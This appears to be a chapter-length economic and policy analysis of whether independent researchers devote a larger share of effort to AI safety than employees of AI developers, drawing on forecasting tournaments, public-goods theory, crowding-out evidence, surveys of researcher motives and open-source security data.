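In the best-known comparison, AI specialists were more worried about AI than other well-informed people were, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness to a technology made people complacent. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 for specialists in various risks and for *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

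This shows that knowing a lot about AI does not necessarily make people complacent, and that people with no attachment to a technology can be much less worried than those who study it. It does not refute Bostrom, because most AI specialists are not insiders in his sense. Many work at universities or research institutes, and some chose the subject because it worried them.

The tournament does not show who is right either. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions overall, and that accuracy had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. However, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level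 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

That error may have affected the superforecasters' view of risk, since people who expect slow progress have less reason to worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of another panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. Outsiders could therefore be too optimistic about safety because they underestimate what AI will be able to do, even if they have no loyalty to a developer.

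The 2026 survey also covered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, putting the chance at 70 per cent against 62, while the general public, furthest from the technology, put it at 35. In another recent survey, 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The events in these surveys differ too much for anyone to compare the numbers directly.

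A fair test of Bostrom's premise would ask the same questions of developers' employees and of equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. The panel behind the 2026 survey could provide one, since its 339 experts come from industry, academia and other fields (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). But the institute combines them into a single group in its main results.

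### Worried employees

Many insiders have said publicly or told reporters that they are worried. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

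Neither source shows what the average employee thinks. People who sign letters or talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and someone can want to slow automated development and still think current models are safe. But the November report points to a weakness in Bostrom's argument. The employees in it were worried about models that outsiders had not seen. When a company's best model is far ahead of its public ones, outsiders may be more optimistic than insiders because they know less.

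Self-selection also complicates any comparison between insiders and outsiders. Some people join a laboratory because they are worried and want to make its systems safer, while others refuse to join, or resign, because of the same worry. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers think its work is dangerous, and that 15 of those 30 leave for independent research groups. The worried share falls from 30 per cent to about 18 inside the company and rises in the groups they join, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone reading a survey taken afterwards could easily mistake the result for groupthink among the insiders, or equally for a bias towards pessimism in the independent groups, like that of the observers in the experiment on deadlines.

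### Correcting the bias

Even if insiders are too optimistic, telling them so may not help. In the experiment with the computer assignment, Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished and to keep this in mind, but their predictions stayed as optimistic as before. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like earlier ones, and to describe how that might happen. This procedure made the students apply their own experience, so no outsider was necessary.

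The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that discussing their reasons and competing for prizes would bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not. Months of argument between outsiders and insiders may likewise change neither side's views.

The predictions of students who lost their optimistic bias were now too late about as often as too early, but the errors were no smaller. A developer who lost the same bias would be more cautious but no better at telling dangerous models from safe ones. That caution might still be very valuable, because releasing a dangerous model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one. But it mainly provides time for safety research, which somebody still has to do.

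Outsiders can find particular flaws that insiders have missed, as they often have in software. They need a fresh perspective and enough access to do this, but the insiders need not be biased. The argument that insiders are biased applies mainly to judging how safe a system is, such as when evaluating models or reviewing a company's safety claims. It gives little reason to expect outsiders to be better at inventing new ways to control a model.

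This limits how much the argument can add to outsiders' productivity. In the earlier example, outsiders who were twice as productive as insiders in all safety work needed a safety share of 5.3 per cent to raise the ratio, compared with the insiders' 10 per cent. Suppose instead that judging safety makes up a quarter of outsiders' safety work, and that they are twice as productive as insiders in that quarter and equally productive in the rest. They would then need a safety share of 8.2 per cent. If poor access also halved their productivity in the rest, they would need 11.3 per cent, which is more than the insiders' share.

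### Beliefs and decisions

A company's decisions are weak evidence of what its employees believe. The Marshall engineers' estimate of the chance that the main engines would fail was more than 300 times their managers' estimate, and the Shuttle flew anyway. Similarly, an AI company could employ many worried researchers and still release a model because its executives disagree with them or expect a rival to release something similar.

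The executives may not be optimistic either, since they called for pacing in September 2026. If they continue only because they don't trust their competitors to stop, an outsider who warns them that their systems are dangerous is telling them what they already believe.

Such an outsider could still be useful to other people. An employee who speaks out may lose their job or valuable shares, and the public may not trust an executive who says that a product is safe. An independent researcher with enough access can tell a government or the company's customers what the insiders already suspect, which might make it harder for the company to carry on as before.

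## Safety as a public good

An engineer who accurately judges the dangers of an AI system may still work on making it more capable, because the employer can sell capability. Bostrom's argument that safety is a public good applies even to insiders like this, whose judgment is unbiased. If the argument holds, safety makes up a larger share of outsiders' contributions than of insiders'.

### Which safety work is a public good

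Nobody can stop others from benefiting from a *public good* (non-excludability), and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else (non-rivalry). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, gives an example of each combination of excludability and rivalry. A stable climate is a public good. An oil reserve is a *private good*, because its owner can keep others out and each barrel burnt leaves less oil. A satellite network is a *club good*, because the operator can lock out people who don't pay, but one more subscriber takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish are a *common good*, because anyone can catch them, but each catch leaves fewer for others.

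Safety work includes several kinds of good:

| Safety work | Can the owner keep others from benefiting? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No | Public |
| A safeguard in one product | Yes for users, no for bystanders whom it protects | No | Club for users, public for bystanders |
| An audit of one model | Yes, unless someone publishes the findings | Yes for the auditors' time, no for the findings | A private service with club or public results |
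| A model's reliability for paying customers | Yes | Hardly | Club, but the developer can charge for it |

A published capabilities method would be as much a public good as a published alignment method. Bostrom describes basic ideas as public goods when he discusses why companies innovate. Safety therefore can't be distinguished from capabilities on the grounds that knowledge is a public good.

A developer that learns how to train a better programming assistant can sell access to it, even if rivals later copy the method, but a developer that makes an AI catastrophe less likely cannot charge the billions of people who are safer as a result. Blomquist and colleagues similarly separate the good itself, a world with safe AI systems, from the tools for achieving it, such as expertise and computing power, which their owners can withhold. Bostrom's premise is most plausible for protection against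 harm to people who are not the developer's customers.

### Safety that customers pay for

Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent some other harms. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one provider's language model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to give the language model, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

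The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and it has no reason to count their losses. The provider may invest too little. An agency's own training benefits only that agency, but the provider's training benefits all of them, and the provider can't recover the full value through fees. Whoever does the most widely useful work can therefore have a weak incentive to do it, even when all the benefits go to paying businesses.

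Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues explain that the incentive is weaker for other harms because they may be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and often fall on third parties. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image may never have used the system that produced it. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pointed out that a company could also lose its users' trust through a risky release, which gives it some long-term reason to be careful. But it found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the case that companies invest too little rested on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

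### Outsiders can free-ride too

Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models would cost 10 million dollars to develop. It would be worth 4 million to each of eight developers and 50 million to everyone else, or 82 million in all. No developer would recover its costs by paying for the work alone, and each would do best if another paid. Relying on others to pay, called *free-riding*, can leave a valuable project unfunded.

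If one developer stood to gain 12 million dollars, it would pay for the whole project even if nobody else contributed, so free-riding is not inevitable. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for powerful states, and it may also apply to the largest AI companies when the research is cheap. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts too little investment in exploratory research, because the costs are fixed and come first, while many of the benefits go to others. The paper favours public grants and suggests that compulsory insurance could also help if it made AI companies or their insurers members of a joint research venture.

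Companies seem to respond to such incentives. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studied 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. The data cover corporate science in general, and safety may be a partial exception. A developer might want rivals to copy its safety methods, since a serious accident at one company could bring distrust and regulation on all of them.

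But none of this shows that outsiders will do better. A university researcher who spends a year on safety does all the work but receives only a tiny fraction of the benefit, and has even less to gain than a developer, which has products to protect. Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that if people give only because they care how much of a public good there is, the fraction who contribute falls towards zero as the population grows. Outsiders far outnumber any developer's staff, so each has many others to rely on to do the work.

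Because safety is a public good, both insiders and outsiders can be expected to do too little of it. This alone does not imply that outsiders will do relatively more, so Bostrom's argument also needs his premise that insiders have more to gain from capabilities work.

### A rule for choosing a project

A simple rule shows how that premise works. Suppose a researcher has to choose between a safety project and a capabilities project. Each would bring some benefit to society, *B*, and some reputation and funding for the researcher, *r*. Each would also affect the researcher's *private stake*, *p*, meaning what they or their employer gain in revenue, pay or equity. The researcher gives a weight α to the benefit to society and full weight to the personal rewards. With *s* for safety and *c* for capabilities, the researcher chooses safety when

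α(*B_s* − *B_c*) > (*r_c* − *r_s*) + (*p_c* − *p_s*).

The left side is how strongly altruism motivates the researcher to work on safety, and the right side is what the researcher gives up by doing so. The last term is close to zero for an outsider with no personal stake.

If α is 0.1 and the safety project is worth 10 units more to society, the left side is 1. Capabilities work brings 0.5 more in reputation and funding, and for an insider it also adds 2 to the private stake. The insider would give up 2.5 by choosing safety, so picks capabilities. The outsider is equally altruistic but would give up only 0.5, so picks safety. If the difference in reputation and funding rises to 1.5, the outsider switches to capabilities too.

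This argument requires only that outsiders have less to lose by choosing safety. Bostrom put it under the heading "Outside participants more altruistic?", and greater altruism would strengthen the effect, but the argument works without it.

The share claim can hold even when the outsider switches to capabilities. In the first case, an insider needs an α above 0.25 to choose safety and an outsider needs one above 0.05. Suppose α follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1 in both groups, so that higher values are rarer. Then 8 per cent of insiders and 61 per cent of outsiders choose safety. When the difference in reputation and funding rises to 1.5, these shares fall to 3 and 22 per cent. Most outsiders then work on capabilities, so the majority claim is false, but a much larger share of outsiders than insiders still chooses safety.

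That result depends on reputation and funding favouring capabilities equally in both groups. If universities, journals and funders rewarded capabilities work by 3 units more than safety work, while the difference inside the company stayed at 0.5, outsiders would give up more than insiders by choosing safety. Some outsiders, such as engineers at rival firms or students who hope for a job at a developer, also have a private stake that isn't close to zero.

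Employees don't choose their projects as freely as the rule assumes. A company can create a safety team and pay its members as much as other employees, which removes most of their personal reason to prefer capabilities work. But the team's size still depends on what the company expects to gain from it, so for insiders the rule describes the employer's choice better than the employee's.

Insiders have a stronger private incentive to do safety work that sells. If reliability work earned an insider 0.5 more than capabilities work, the extra earnings would exactly offset the difference in reputation, and an insider with any altruism at all would choose reliability. Outsiders would still need an α above 0.05. Under this rule, insiders should therefore be keen to prevent errors that annoy customers, while outsiders should have an advantage in preventing harm to everyone else.

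Even there, *B_s* and *B_c* stand for the researcher's beliefs about social benefit. Someone who thinks faster medical progress outweighs the risks of AI will see more social benefit in capabilities, and greater altruism will strengthen their preference for capabilities work.

### When insiders do less because outsiders do more

The benefit of another safety project also depends on how many others are under way. If outsiders are already working on the most valuable problems, a developer has less reason to work on them itself and may cut its own safety work, an effect called *crowding out*. The condition for a tilt towards safety did not account for crowding out because it held insiders' effort fixed.

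*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard theory. In its model, each contributor cares about the total amount of the good and decides what to give after taking the others' gifts into account. If money moves from one contributor to another, the recipient gives more, the other gives less, and the total stays the same. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) describes a consequence for public funding. If a government taxes the contributors a fixed amount and spends the money on the same good, they cut their own gifts by the full amount of the tax.

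A company might voluntarily spend 50 million dollars a year on safety research. If a government taxed it 30 million and gave the money to independent researchers for the same kind of work, then in the theory the company would cut its own spending to 20 million and the total would stay at 50 million. With a tax of 80 million, the total would rise, because the company can't cut its spending below zero. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020) stress in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the result holds only for transfers among contributors, and only if none of them stops contributing.

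Crowding out is incomplete when someone else, such as a charitable foundation, provides the money, because the developer is no poorer, but it can still be severe. In the version that Faias and colleagues describe, a contributor bases the total it wants on its own resources plus whatever others supply. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers wants total safety work to equal a tenth of that sum. On its own, it assigns 100 people to safety. If outsiders supply another 100, the sum rises to 1,100 and the developer wants 110 safety workers in total, so it needs only 10 of its own.

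In the earlier example, 500 outsiders joined 1,000 insiders, and 100 of the newcomers worked on safety. The effect on the safety share depends on how many insiders remain in safety work, assuming that the others move to capabilities:

| Insiders still working on safety | All safety workers | Safety share of all 1,500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 13.3% |
| 50 | 150 | 10.0% |
| 40 | 140 | 9.3% |
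| 10 | 110 | 7.3% |

The share was 10 per cent before the outsiders arrived, so the outsiders lower it if the developer cuts more than one safety worker for every two they supply. With 40 insiders left, there are more safety workers than before, but the share has fallen. In the earlier example with a deadline, the dangerous system would arrive after 6.6 years instead of ten, and the control method would still arrive nearly two years after it, as it would have without outsiders.

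### How much crowding out happens

Charities provide the most direct evidence. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier research, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed lower donations where government support was higher. Each extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with an average increase of 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory. The safety share in the example would fall to 9.1 per cent if AI companies behaved like the people in the experiments, and rise to 13.7 per cent if they behaved like donors outside the laboratory.

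Companies probably have more reason than donors to keep up their own contributions. A developer's safety staff also protect its products, and they can study unreleased models that outsiders never see. Outside work is a poor substitute for either. A developer that wanted to save money would probably first cut its general research on published methods, for which outside work is a much better substitute.

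Evidence on corporate research suggests that the effect depends on what outsiders produce. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, studied US listed companies between 1980 and 2015. To separate the influence of universities from that of new technology, they used changes in federal research budgets that depended on who sat on the relevant congressional subcommittees. A one-standard-deviation increase in relevant university patents cut a company's own patents by about 51 per cent and its scientific publications by about 33 per cent. A similar increase in relevant doctoral dissertations, their measure of trained people, raised patents by about 53 per cent and publications by about 22 per cent. University papers alone had little effect, although the journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports that they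 encouraged more corporate research in the life sciences and at companies close to the technological frontier.

By analogy, a finished safety tool from outside might replace a developer's own safety work, while a programme that trained safety researchers might increase it, because the developer could hire them. The analogy is weaker for tools than for people. Arora and colleagues suspect that university patents reduced corporate research partly because start-ups used them to compete with established companies, whereas a free safety method doesn't take customers from anyone.

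Outside research can also prompt companies to do more work of their own. In 1986, two IBM researchers discovered a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures, and scientists around the world built on their paper. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, reports that 16 IBM patents cited the original paper and another 563 cited the outside research that followed. The 16 patents were worth an estimated $146 million to IBM, and the 563 an estimated $1.9 billion.

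To find out whether this was typical, Shvadron used the fact that some papers by company scientists happened to appear in the same journal issue as work by famous researchers, which led more people to notice them and build on them. Companies whose papers attracted more follow-up research went on to invest more in science, patent more successfully and keep more of their researchers. One likely reason is that outside interest showed managers which projects were promising. If outsiders took up a safety method that a developer had published, the developer's safety team might likewise find it easier to get staff and computing power. But a capabilities team would benefit in the same way, and its results are easier to turn into products.

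Crowding out may also affect capabilities work, which would strengthen the case for outsiders. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Saint-Paul in which free innovations can displace so much commercial innovation that progress slows, though he does not apply the idea to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an extreme form of openness in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its capabilities findings. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each takes into account all the danger its research adds. With three laboratories, the share they put into research falls to 0.06 per cent, the level they would choose if they coordinated. If they stopped competing for a prize but kept their findings private, the share would be 0.33 per cent. The result is fragile, because a laboratory that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up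 again.

### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a public good could discourage companies from investing in it. A company that expects to share the results of safety research it pays for may prefer to wait for someone else to do the research. The label could also dilute responsibility by making safety seem like everyone's job, which may suit the few developers and states that create most of the risk and have the most power to reduce it. For instance, a developer might point to independent research on its models as a reason to do less of its own.

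They also raise an objection about fairness. Countries that build no advanced AI would share the risks, but they may see common safety requirements as a barrier to their own development, much as poorer countries have seen limits on emissions. Sharing some safety work also spreads capabilities, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can share incident procedures, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms fairly safely, but that alignment research and improvements in reliability are much harder to separate from capabilities. Calling safety a public good might even encourage safetywashing, by giving capabilities researchers another reason to describe their work as safety.

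Even for work that is clearly about safety, the value of outside help depends on how individual contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues explain that some problems need only a single breakthrough. A new way to prove that a system is safe might be such a breakthrough. Outsiders could be very useful on these problems even if most of them failed. Other problems, such as agreeing on common standards, need contributions from nearly everyone.

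Safety can also depend on the weakest link, just as a disease can spread from the one country that fails to contain it. An outsider who publishes a cheap, effective safeguard makes it available even to the least careful developer, though someone may still have to make that developer use it.

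## Are outsiders more altruistic?

Outsiders may prefer safety work because they care more about other people than insiders do, or only because they own no shares in the company that would profit from a more capable model. Bostrom allows for both explanations. He suggests that external researchers and their funders are more likely to put effort into safety than a developer would be if it directed the same effort, because insiders probably have stronger non-altruistic motives for making AI more effective.

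This is a form of the share claim, but it compares outsiders with one developer rather than with insiders in general, so the answer can vary by company. It also covers the research's funders, since a researcher with no strong feelings about safety may work on it for years because a foundation offers grants.

### Altruists and people without shares

Suppose a doctoral student studies deceptive models because their supervisor has a grant for it. The student owns no AI shares, so they have no private stake in capabilities, but if the next grant is for faster training, they will probably work on that instead. An altruistic student would be more likely to look for other funding to continue the safety work.

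An altruist can also have a large private stake. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a foundation that funds outside safety research to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. He thinks the technology such companies are building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. In reply to readers, he said he would accept Anthropic shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. He already owned shares in AI-related companies before he moved, so outsiders can have a financial stake too.

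If outsiders' advantage comes only from having no stake, a developer could reproduce some of it by paying its safety staff cash equal to the value of their shares. Carlsmith points out that if safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have more reason to choose capabilities. Cash would not remove other pressures. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought that shares had little effect on their own judgement compared with their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

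### Skill and enjoyment

In a note, Bostrom concedes that outsiders may also have selfish reasons to prefer capabilities work, since it might be more fun or a better way to show skill. He expects the most talented young researchers to want to show skill the most, because they have the most to gain from attracting attention. They may be hoping for a job at a developer. One of Carlsmith's readers put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

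Safety work has become a better way to impress employers since 2017. Many AI safety research fellowships now accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and developers' safety teams hire from them. This weakens the objection about skill, but it also makes motives harder to infer, because ambitious and altruistic students may apply to the same programmes. Both add to the outsiders' safety share as long as the prestige comes from safety work.

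Enjoyment of the work is harder for a funder to offset. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has spent most of his career at a university. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI company employees, he recalls playing down colleagues' warnings so that he "could keep doing the work I loved". He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, and he changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that a researcher who doesn't depend on a developer's salary can still have a strong personal reason to think capabilities work is harmless.

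### When outsiders dilute a developer's focus

Bostrom also says that his argument might go into reverse for a group that is exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety. Openness would then bring in people who are less conscientious than the group itself. Suppose 300 equally productive outsiders, 20 per cent of whom work on safety, could join either of two laboratories:

| | Researchers | Working on safety | Safety share |
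|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A alone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Laboratory A with the outsiders | 1,300 | 160 | 12.3% |
| Laboratory B alone | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Laboratory B with the outsiders | 500 | 140 | 28% |

The same people raise the share of safety work on A's systems and lower it on B's. The effect is larger for B, which is small enough that the newcomers outnumber its own staff.

However, the whole field's safety share can rise or stay the same even when B's falls. Before the outsiders arrive, 15 per cent of the two laboratories' researchers work on safety. If the outsiders join B and would not otherwise have worked on AI, the overall share rises to 16 per cent. If they would have done the same mix of work elsewhere, the overall share does not change. The fall in B's share matters most if B is likely to build the first dangerous system, because the balance of work on that system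 may matter more than the field's average.

A laboratory also has to know that it resembles B. In another note, Bostrom warns that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether they are or not, so they could easily use the argument as a rationalisation. Similarly, Bengio says that each American AI company claims that it alone would deploy the most powerful systems morally. If a laboratory's safety share were 15 per cent but it believed the share was 40, it would turn away outsiders who would have raised it. The laboratory would also have little reason to look for the mistake, because secrecy protects its revenue.

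### What surveys show about motives

Surveys have asked researchers about their beliefs more often than about their motives. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

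Alexander uses these figures to argue that companies did not invent the danger for commercial reasons, since experts outside them are just as concerned. If insiders and outsiders are equally concerned, that also counts against the idea that outsiders are especially altruistic, though the two groups may still choose different work because their rewards differ.

Despite their concern, few of the respondents did safety research themselves. Only about 4 per cent of the papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024 were about safety. People can sincerely want more safety research and still prefer that others do it, as the theory of public goods predicts. Lack of knowledge may be another reason. In a separate survey, 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea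 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Altruistic people do not necessarily put AI first either. A 2024 survey covered about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but excluded those doing technical alignment research. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and research on how best to give as more promising than reducing risks from AI, though they expected others in the movement to rate AI risk highest. Funding was closer to that expectation than to their actual views. The movement's largest funders seem to have cared more about AI risk than its ordinary members did, which may be why Bostrom was right to include funders in his comparison.

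The same organisers surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, but the sample can't show how altruistic the field is. They recruited through two online forums popular with effective altruists and people worried about AI. They also rewarded each response with a $40 donation to charity, which gave people with no interest in charity little reason to take part.

Some insiders were worried about AI long before they could profit from it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, had spent almost a decade on the problem, starting before language models made money. Alexander makes the same point about the heads of AI companies, many of whom warned about AI before they entered the industry. Early concern is good evidence that a belief is sincere, but weaker evidence of what the same person will decide later,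 when acting on that belief may cost them a great deal of money.

### Who pays the outsiders

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Carlsmith left, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. A 2026 survey of conference papers found that researchers credited it as a funder in 120 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. The next two charitable funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, had 10 and 8 credits. Charity-funded outside safety research therefore depends heavily on one foundation, and could shrink quickly if that foundation changed its priorities.

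But 120 papers are only about one in twenty, and roughly three-quarters of the safety papers had no detected link to any specialist safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links because it covered only a fixed list of organisations and part of each paper. Even so, ordinary university funding and academic rewards probably supported much of this research. Altruism may explain the field's beginnings better than its recent growth. Researchers who came for ordinary academic reasons don't depend on one foundation, but they may leave if another subject becomes more fashionable.

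Insiders may also become important funders of outside work. According to an employee who replied to Carlsmith, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. An early employee with shares worth $10 million could donate $5 million of them, and the company would add $15 million. The money can go to many kinds of charity. If some of it supports independent safety research, that research will have funders who care about safety, but its funding will also depend on Anthropic's share price. If a decision to slow down halved the price, the charities in this example would receive $10 million instead of $20 million.

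### Where fellows go

MATS, a prominent fellowship programme, reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded safety organisations. A separate attempt to trace the alumni of several programmes also arrived at about 80 per cent, with warnings about data quality.

A programme that surveys its own alumni has an interest in the result, and alumni who have left the field may be less likely to answer. If 70 per cent of alumni respond and 80 per cent of those work on safety, the true figure could be anywhere from 56 to 86 per cent, depending on what the others are doing. "Working on safety" can also include a job on a developer's safety team, which makes the person an insider. The figure also does not show how many would have worked on safety anyway, since a programme that rejects almost everyone can choose people who are already committed.

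The share claim would still hold for fellows if only 40 per cent of them stayed in safety, because that is four times the 10 per cent assumed for insiders in the earlier examples. It is harder to extend the claim to outsiders as a whole, because fellows are a small, carefully chosen group, whereas a developer that publishes its code gives it to everyone.

Future fellows may also find it harder to stay in safety work. Fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but safety organisations are short of experienced people to supervise them and increasingly want recruits who can work independently. Someone who can't find a safety job may take a capabilities job that uses the same skills, even if their motives have not changed.

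### From safety circles to capabilities

Other people move to capabilities by choice. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and has received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do office jobs. Its eventual aim is to automate all work, which the founders expected to bring enormous economic growth and higher living standards.

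This need not mean that they became less altruistic. Bostrom explains why an altruist might want faster AI progress. Almost 1 per cent of humanity dies each year, so developing superintelligent AI even slightly sooner could save many people alive today if it greatly reduced the death rate. This is a reason for speed if those people take strong priority over future generations, but someone who counts all generations equally has more reason to reduce the risk of extinction, even if that delays superintelligent AI.

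The founders also stood to gain from owning a company, so we can't tell from their move which motive was stronger. It does show that people trained with money meant to help outsiders understand AI can later make AI more capable. One company is little evidence of how often this happens, and Epoch's research was mainly about measuring and forecasting AI, so its staff may not have been committed to safety.

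### Whether to join a frontier company

Safety researchers disagree about whether working at a frontier company helps. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of risks and support regulation. But he thinks a safety researcher can do good even at a company that is harmful overall, so his decision to work there does not depend entirely on that judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has argued that if the company slowed down, rivals who don't believe in the risks would simply welcome a better chance to win.

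Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. Anthropic already employs a large share of safety specialists, which could encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise it. Employees may also absorb their colleagues' views, or give the company a reputation for safety it doesn't deserve. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except specifically about his work there, but he expected informal pressure to remain.

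In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff who stayed publicly agreed that the industry might be racing towards catastrophe. Benton, writing two weeks after leaving the company, describes former colleagues as well-meaning but trapped. He says they worry that less conscientious people would replace them if they left, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. He chose to join METR because he doubted that governments would restrain AI development unless outsiders could see what the companies were doing.

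The following month, Bengio asked people who prioritise safety to leave AI companies and invited them to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He acknowledged that employees have access to far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that company safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

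The effect of leaving depends on who goes and who takes their place. Suppose companies employ 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 0.111. Twenty of them leave to do safety work at a non-profit, where poorer access makes each of them half as productive as a company safety researcher:

| Who leaves | What the companies do | Safety output | Capabilities output | Ratio |
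|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 safety researchers | Leave the posts empty | 90 | 900 | 0.100 |
| 20 safety researchers | Hire people new to AI for safety | 110 | 900 | 0.122 |
| 20 capabilities researchers | Leave the posts empty | 110 | 880 | 0.125 |
| 20 capabilities researchers | Hire people new to AI for capabilities | 110 | 900 | 0.122 |

The ratio rises when capabilities researchers leave, whether or not the companies replace them, but when safety researchers leave it rises only if the companies find enough new ones. Hiring from other safety organisations would not count, because those organisations would lose the researchers. An appeal to people who already prioritise safety therefore mainly targets those whose departure is least certain to help.

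The calculation leaves out some of Bengio's reasons. If a safety team's work mainly helps its company release the next model sooner, the field loses less when the team shrinks. A public resignation may also persuade a government to act. LawZero may offer better conditions than the example assumes, since Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But if a company's most worried employees all left, fewer people inside could object to a dangerous release or tell outsiders about it.

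## Evidence from software security

Software projects have given outsiders access for decades, so their records show what outsiders do with it. *Open-source software* is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, and many projects accept changes from strangers. Contributors can add features, which is like capabilities work, or look for security flaws, which is like safety work. A more secure program protects all its users, whoever did the work, so security is largely a public good. Security work is also hard to notice, because its best result is that no attack succeeds, and many programmers find it dull.

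### What open-source contributors work on

In 2020 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, and researchers at Harvard surveyed contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS). In announcing the *2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, the Linux Foundation (2020) reported that respondents spent an average of 2.27 per cent of their contribution time on security and had little wish to spend more. They contributed mainly to add a feature or fix they needed, to enjoy learning, and to do creative or enjoyable work.

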